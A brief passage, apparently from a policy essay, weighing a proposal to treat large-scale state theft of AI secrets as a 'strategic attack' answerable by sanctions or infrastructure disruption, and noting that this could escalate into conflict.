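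Threatening to retaliate for theft does not resolve the dilemma either. *America's Endangered AI* recommends that Washington declare large-scale theft of AI secrets a "strategic attack" that could lead to sanctions or, if necessary, to disrupting an adversary's infrastructure. This might discourage some thieves, but a state that stole a model only to keep up could then end up in a conflict over sabotage.
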